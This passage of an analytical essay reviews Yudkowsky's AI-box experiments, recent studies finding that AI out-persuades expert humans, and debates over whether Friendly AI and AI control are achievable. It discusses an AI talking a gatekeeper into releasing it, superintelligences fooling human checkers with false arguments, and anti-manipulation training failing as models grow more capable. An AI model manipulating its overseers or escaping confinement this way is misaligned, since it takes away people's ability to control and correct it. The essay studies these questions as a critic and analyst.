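Adding up these results would be a mistake, because some games go unreported and people may be less likely to write about ones in which the gatekeeper simply kept refusing. Under Datawitch's post, one reader mentioned having "predictably" won as the gatekeeper without reporting it, and wondered how many others had done the same. Another had won easily in about 2015. Suppose, for illustration, that AI players win 10 games in 100, and that people write up 9 of the 10 wins but only 9 of the 90 losses. Readers would see nine wins and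 nine losses and conclude that the AI player has an even chance, when the true figure is one in ten. A weaker bias would mislead readers less, but nobody knows how strong the real bias is. Wins can be missed too. Tuxedage believed that only Yudkowsky had previously won as the AI in a recorded game, but another player soon wrote in to correct him.

Another of Datawitch's readers tried to get around the problem by offering a bet. He would play gatekeeper at ten to one odds, risking between $10,000 and $100,000 of his own money against a tenth as much, with a referee from the community. Anyone with a better than one in eleven chance of winning would profit on average. He predicted that nobody would accept. If someone did, the result would be more informative than most of the volunteered reports, because the gatekeeper would have a serious reason to keep the AI in the box.

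Another reader suggested looking at prisons, where inmates have a strong motive to talk staff into letting them out and almost always fail. Someone who had worked in a hospital system replied that escapes do happen, recalling two alerts about prisoners who had slipped away from their escorts. Slipping away is different from persuading a guard, so the comparison still suggests that ordinary people rarely persuade guards to release them. It doesn't show whether an AI that is much better at persuasion would also fail.

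### Experiments on persuasion by AI

When Yudkowsky ran his AI-box experiments, no AI could hold a persuasive conversation, so a person had to play the AI. Researchers have since measured AI persuasion directly, with thousands of people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plans in advance. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Software assigned partners at random, and participants didn't know whether theirs was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

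| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points above the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters could choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to roughly human message length and typing speed, which reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

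Yudkowsky couldn't have known this in 2002, but it bears on the box games. A person playing the AI types at human speed, so even a very good player lacks what seems to have been the real AIs' main advantage. The results of games played by people may therefore understate what an AI could do in the same chat window.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for it increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while an AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

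Hackenburg and colleagues also keep most of their transcripts private, and have published only 24 examples. They withhold the rest partly because the conversations contain personal data and partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive AIs. Garret's objection has much less force here because the researchers announced the experiments beforehand, assigned partners at random, counted people who weren't persuaded along with those who were, and released enough data for others to check the results. Yudkowsky's games had secret transcripts and almost none of these safeguards.

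But changing an opinion, as participants did in these experiments, is quite different from opening a box. A participant who moves from 40 to 53 on a policy question gives up nothing and breaks no promise. The cash prizes went to persuaders, and nobody paid the participants to hold firm. The gatekeeper makes a single yes-or-no decision after announcing that the answer will be no. An average shift of 13 points doesn't show how many people that resolved would give way.

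Two of the results come a bit closer to the AI-box experiments. Among participants who began by opposing the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. Donors gave up real money, much as the early gatekeepers gave up $10 or $20. But the opponents had not claimed that nothing could change their minds, and the donors had not resolved to keep their pound.

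Gatekeepers also know that the other side is trying to persuade them, which might put them on guard. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI argued people out of conspiracy beliefs. When the researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, belief still fell by 9.1 points. That was about 1.8 points less than in the standard version, a difference well within the margin of error. The warning didn't protect these people much, though a warning is a weaker safeguard than a public vow with money behind it.

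The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and a few months after the donation experiment they could detect no effect on a new donation. This fading would matter a great deal in an election campaign, but it is less reassuring for an AI box, because a gatekeeper who later regrets opening the box has already let the AI out.

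How people encounter an argument also seems to matter. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

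Velez and his colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that superhuman persuasion in studies hasn't translated into the real world at all. The AI-box game is one of the few situations where the listener can't leave, because the rules oblige the gatekeeper to stay for two hours with someone openly arguing for release. The open conversation is therefore the closer comparison. A real gatekeeper could walk away, unless reading the AI's messages was their job.

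The box rules also allow lying. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AIs to persuade people with information, whereas the AI player in a box game may persuade or manipulate. But the distinction is hard to apply in practice, because participants in the policy experiments were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion.

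To test the original claim, researchers would need people who say publicly that nothing could make them open the box. They could have an actual AI play the AI, assign small or large stakes at random, and have an independent reader check the logs. Announcing every game in advance would let them count every refusal as well as every release.

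## What the post says about Friendly AI, and how it has held up

Near the end of *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky writes that Friendly AI is "not truly impossible", and in the next paragraph he tells readers that building one is impossible. Both statements can be true, because the second uses "impossible" in the post's own sense, to describe a problem that nobody can yet see how to solve.

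Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether Friendly AI is beyond human ability, or beyond his own. He says he can see that it isn't truly impossible, but he gives no argument for this.

As a younger man, Yudkowsky complained that nobody could develop a precise theory of intelligence, prove an AI correct or comprehend the nature of morality. Friendly AI looked hopeless because anyone who wanted to build a machine with reliably good goals, and to know that they had succeeded, would seem to need something close to all three.

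Yudkowsky makes three claims about the problem of Friendly AI. He thinks AI researchers who call it impossible haven't tried to solve it, and would lack the intent to solve it even if they sat down to try. He says he can't honestly put a probability on success. And he thinks people should be very suspicious of any proposal that seems to need only an ordinary effort. The first claim is a guess about other people, and he offers no evidence for it, but he supports the other two with arguments that readers can check.

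### The refusal to give odds

People kept asking Yudkowsky how likely it was that humanity would survive, or that he would build a Friendly AI. He answered that he didn't know how to estimate the chance, but that it wasn't zero because the problem wasn't truly impossible. He had solved other problems that once looked impossible to him, but this one was harder than any of them, and he planned to work on it for longer. The chance also depended on his own choices and on things he hadn't thought of, so any estimate would be "wildly unstable".

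Yudkowsky had made bolder predictions in 1999, when he gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving. He also expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, so his later caution deserves some credit.

A commenter under *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* objected that the "outside view" is most suitable when probabilities are this uncertain. Taking the outside view means ignoring the details of a problem, finding a group of similar cases, and asking how often people succeeded in them. Yudkowsky has just said that he can't turn the details into a number, so he loses little by ignoring them.

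The difficulty is choosing the group. Friendly AI resembles the flying machine, which people once called impossible and then built, but it also resembles a complicated program that has to work the first time anyone runs it. If, for illustration, the first comparison implies a 20 per cent chance of success and the second implies 0.1 per cent, someone who trusts them equally gets about 10 per cent. Someone who gives the first only a tenth of the weight gets 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 2 per cent. The estimate is unstable, as Yudkowsky says, but no weighting of these two comparisons would make success likely.

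Even without naming a probability, a donor who supports Yudkowsky's institute instead of a vaccine programme is acting as if its chance of success is above some threshold. Carl Shulman, who had let Yudkowsky out of the box in one of the experiments, argued with him about this some years later. Yudkowsky replied that donors only needed to compare how plausible different efforts were, without absolute numbers. He asked what chance people would have given him of winning the AI-box games, and said that the rules people used to dismiss Friendly AI would also have led them to dismiss Google and Apple.

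Shulman answered that investors estimate such things all the time, using the founders' abilities and the record of similar companies. He thought this method would have given Apple between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of enormous success. He also noted that Yudkowsky had picked Apple knowing how it turned out. Shulman's argument is stronger. If a method gives each of 500 companies a 1 in 500 chance and one of them becomes Apple, its estimates were accurate. Yudkowsky's reply works for a donor choosing between two groups that are both trying to build Friendly AI, but not for one deciding whether to fund work on the problem.

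### The distrust of cheap solutions

Yudkowsky lists three "bright suggestions" that people brought him: build a community of AIs that would be Friendly as a whole even though no single member was trustworthy, keep an AI in a box, or "just make an AI that does X". He says the flaws in each would take a long time to explain, and instead offers the general rule that these proposals can't work because Friendly AI is impossible.

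This doesn't follow if "impossible" only means that nobody can see a solution, because the person making the proposal claims to have seen one and may be right. Yudkowsky must also assume that people have already looked for easy solutions and found none. But he also says that AI researchers haven't spent even five minutes on the problem, and if so, there could be easy solutions that nobody has noticed. In 2008 his rule rested mainly on the search he and a few colleagues had done. It has a firmer basis now that many more people have looked.

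One commenter offered the Wright brothers as a counterexample, calling their aeroplane a clever shortcut, "a cheap way out" that ended the era when people called heavier-than-air flight impossible. Anyone judging by apparent effort would have backed Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, who had $50,000 from the US War Department, while the brothers spent about $1,000 of their own. Langley's machine crashed into the Potomac twice.

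Yudkowsky could reply that the Wrights worked hard for their success, flying gliders for three seasons and testing some 200 wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel. That is fair, but it means that how hard a proposal looks doesn't show how much thought went into it. The brothers' advantage was that they had worked out what was stopping everyone else. Wilbur Wright thought that other inventors already had good enough wings and engines but couldn't balance and steer, so the brothers worked on control. This is Yudkowsky's own rule about stating exactly why something is impossible, and it is a much better way to judge a proposal than asking how hard it looks.

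Yudkowsky allows that an easy shortcut might exist, in which case "I suppose you could take it", but he had never found one for any impossible problem he had worked on. His suspicion is therefore best read as a reason to check simple proposals carefully. Most of them probably fail, so rejecting them all would nearly always be right, but it would also mean rejecting any that worked.

Later progress in AI gave Yudkowsky reason to be less sure that hard problems need complicated solutions. In September 2021 he took questions from invited, mostly anonymous participants about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In the transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), he says he was very unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity a system needs before it starts to generalise, and by how fast such systems improve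 with more computing power. Engineers had made AI far more capable without the precise theory of intelligence he once thought impossible. This shows that he could overestimate how much complexity a problem required, though not that making AI safe will be as simple.

In the same conversation, he also criticized newer versions of the 2008 proposals. One participant suggested using AI only on well-specified problems, where people would understand why each action was good before approving it, and called this a form of boxing. Yudkowsky answered that an AI weak enough for people to check this way would be too weak to save the world, by which he meant stopping others from building a dangerous AI. Another suggestion was to give the human checkers AI helpers, or have them check an AI's arguments instead of its designs. He replied that a superintelligence could fool the checkers with false arguments,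 so they would need a reason to trust it before reading its arguments.

These are better objections than the general rule because people can answer them, and one participant did. He proposed starting from what engineers could do without AI and using AI only to speed up steps that people could check. Yudkowsky's first objection was that somebody with stolen code and an easier, unsafe method would end the world 50 years of research sooner. He also doubted that the faster version would stay faithful to the slow one.

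### What Yudkowsky said later

Yudkowsky had become much gloomier by then. Asked how he would direct other people's research, he said he didn't know, and that he couldn't see "a way out through hard work alone". He hoped for a miracle, meaning that his picture of the world would turn out to be wrong in some helpful way. He thought people could put themselves in a better position to use one by "trying to die with more dignity".

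Yudkowsky once came close to calling the problem unsolvable, when he said that everyone was waiting on a miracle "for alignment to be possible at all", even if the first developers had a two-year lead. But he had defined a miracle as a mistake in his own model, so this is still "impossible" in the sense of the 2008 post. Elsewhere he said that aligning a powerful enough AI was too hard to do in the two years before someone else built a dangerous one.

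Yudkowsky's exchange with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro also concerned a proof that nobody could yet give. Omohundro wanted developers to deploy only systems with mathematically proven limits on their behaviour, and saw no fundamental obstacle. Yudkowsky asked what the theorem would prove. A neural network is a huge collection of numbers, and engineers can prove limits on the rounding errors when a computer multiplies them, but he didn't think rounding errors were the danger. He wanted to know how facts about the numbers could establish what the system was trying to do in the world. He said that nobody could dismiss this gap "even if it's a solvable problem". Years earlier, he had wanted to tell his younger self to stop complaining that nobody could prove an AI correct. He was now raising much the same difficulty with Omohundro, though he could now identify where the proof would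 fail.

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, and that survival was "unattainable". An imaginary reader asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke, and he says it is, but his wording makes that hard to believe. Even in this post, he is predicting what people will do, and he complains that they won't try very hard.

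Yudkowsky also brings back probabilities in this piece, measuring dignity by the logarithm of the odds that humanity survives. If the chance of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). Each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit. Going from 50 per cent to 67 per cent adds a bit, and so does going from one chance in a million to two, although both of those round to 0 per cent. A person who can judge how much each of two projects would multiply the odds can therefore compare them without knowing the overall chance. This is a more careful version of what he had told Shulman about donors.

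Yudkowsky's 2022 advice fits less well with the intent to solve. In 2008 he warned against settling for an uncertain chance of success, but in 2022 he advised people to care about improving the odds and not to set their hearts on surviving. He changed his advice because he worried that people who couldn't bear to lose would assume away one difficulty after another until their plan had little to do with the real world. The earlier essay also warns against false solutions, but it treats the demand for a real solution as the cure. By 2022 he seems to have thought that the same demand could drive people to accept a false solution.

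*AGI Ruin*, which he published two months later, answers the question directly. It is a long list of reasons to expect disaster, but Yudkowsky writes that "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle." He thinks that if people received a textbook from a hundred years in the future, filled with simple ideas that work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also thinks human scientists might solve every problem on his list if they had a century and unlimited retries. But he believes that they have much less time and that their first serious failure would kill everyone.

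If the textbook would contain simple ideas, he also has to accept that a good solution might look like an ordinary effort once somebody had found it. The hard part would be finding it and knowing it was right.

His standards had fallen a long way by this point. In 2008 he wanted an AI with reliably good goals. In *AGI Ruin* he says he would accept a powerful AI that carried out one decisive task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. In 2021 he had thought it possible in principle to build an AI that was superhuman only at engineering proteins and tiny machines, and didn't want to improve itself. That is rather like the "AI that does X" he used to dismiss, although he never thought anyone could *just* make one.

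In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". That condition leaves room for better techniques that nobody has yet. They call for a worldwide halt. In 2021 Yudkowsky had mentioned a fictional world that shut down progress in computing, and said that "Earth was never going to go down that route". By 2025 he was asking governments to do something close to it. He still thought Friendly AI was solvable in principle, but instead of trying to solve it in time, he was now trying to get more time, which he had also thought was out of reach.

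### Whether control is impossible in the strict sense

In *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* (2023), Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI safety research, links to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay and questions the assumption that enough study will make the control problem look easier. He argues that no method could keep self-sufficient, learning machines safe indefinitely, because they would affect the world in more ways than any control system could track and correct, even one built into the machines. Changes that helped the machines persist and spread would accumulate, and the conditions that suit machines aren't the ones people need to live.

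Ellen argues that control is impossible but has not yet proved it. If the argument is right, Friendly AI is like trisecting an angle with a straightedge and compass, and intending to solve it is a mistake. But trisection can be proved impossible because geometers agree exactly on what the tools can do, and nobody has defined "control", "safe" or "self-sufficient" that precisely.

Existing theorems don't settle the question either. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its output has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This rules out a universal safety checker, but the builders of a Friendly AI would need to verify only one program, and they could design it to be easier to verify.

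Ellen and Yudkowsky both want people to stop building such systems. Yudkowsky thinks a halt would give researchers time to find a solution, but if Ellen is right, the halt would have to be permanent.

### Working on small pieces

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, took a more hopeful view in *Hack Away at the Edges* (2011). He doubted that smart people would solve Friendly AI by sitting in silence and thinking hard. If anyone could solve it, he wrote, it would be dozens or hundreds of people working on the parts where they could make progress and doing much tedious work. He thought most supposed breakthroughs had happened this way. Thomas Edison, for example, built on the work of 22 earlier inventors of the incandescent lamp.

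Muehlhauser's main example is the Polymath Project of 2009, in which the mathematician Timothy Gowers used his blog to invite anyone to help solve a hard problem. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably solved a harder problem that included the original. A commenter who had taken part in the project thought it was a poor example of many people making progress together. He said that the talent of Gowers and Terence Tao, both Fields Medallists, had been critical, and that later projects struggled to finish without a mathematician of that kind at the centre.

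Another difference is that mathematicians can check each step of a proof, so the Polymath contributors could tell which of their small advances were real. AI researchers have no comparable way to check whether a superintelligence would have good goals, short of building it, and by then a mistake might be fatal.

Another commenter warned that putting people and money into a problem that seems impossible can create bad incentives and fill a field with "cargo-cult work", which looks like research but achieves nothing. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that this had largely happened. He thought that, with a few exceptions, alignment researchers avoided the hard problems and chose projects they knew would succeed and produce a paper. This was his own opinion, and most of the field disagreed with him. He had made the same complaint in 2008 about people who only want to have tried.

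When a participant said that people solve big problems by solving many small ones, Yudkowsky answered that he probably valued such work no less. He suspected that the participant expected more time and an easier problem than he did. He predicted that people would end up facing an AI they couldn't understand, with many papers on "small problems" that had never led to anything larger.

Part of his worry was that a fix that works on a weak AI may not last as the AI becomes more capable. In the same conversation, he gave the example of developers who train a young AI to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain special contexts, then make it much more intelligent without retraining it. He expected the AI to work out that the answer is 4, because its general ability to reason would be stronger than the patch. He thought that training an AI not to manipulate people could fail in the same way. Researchers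 could test this by applying the same fix to increasingly large models. If the fix kept working, that would be evidence against his view, but it wouldn't be conclusive, since he expects the worst failures only in systems smarter than the people testing them.
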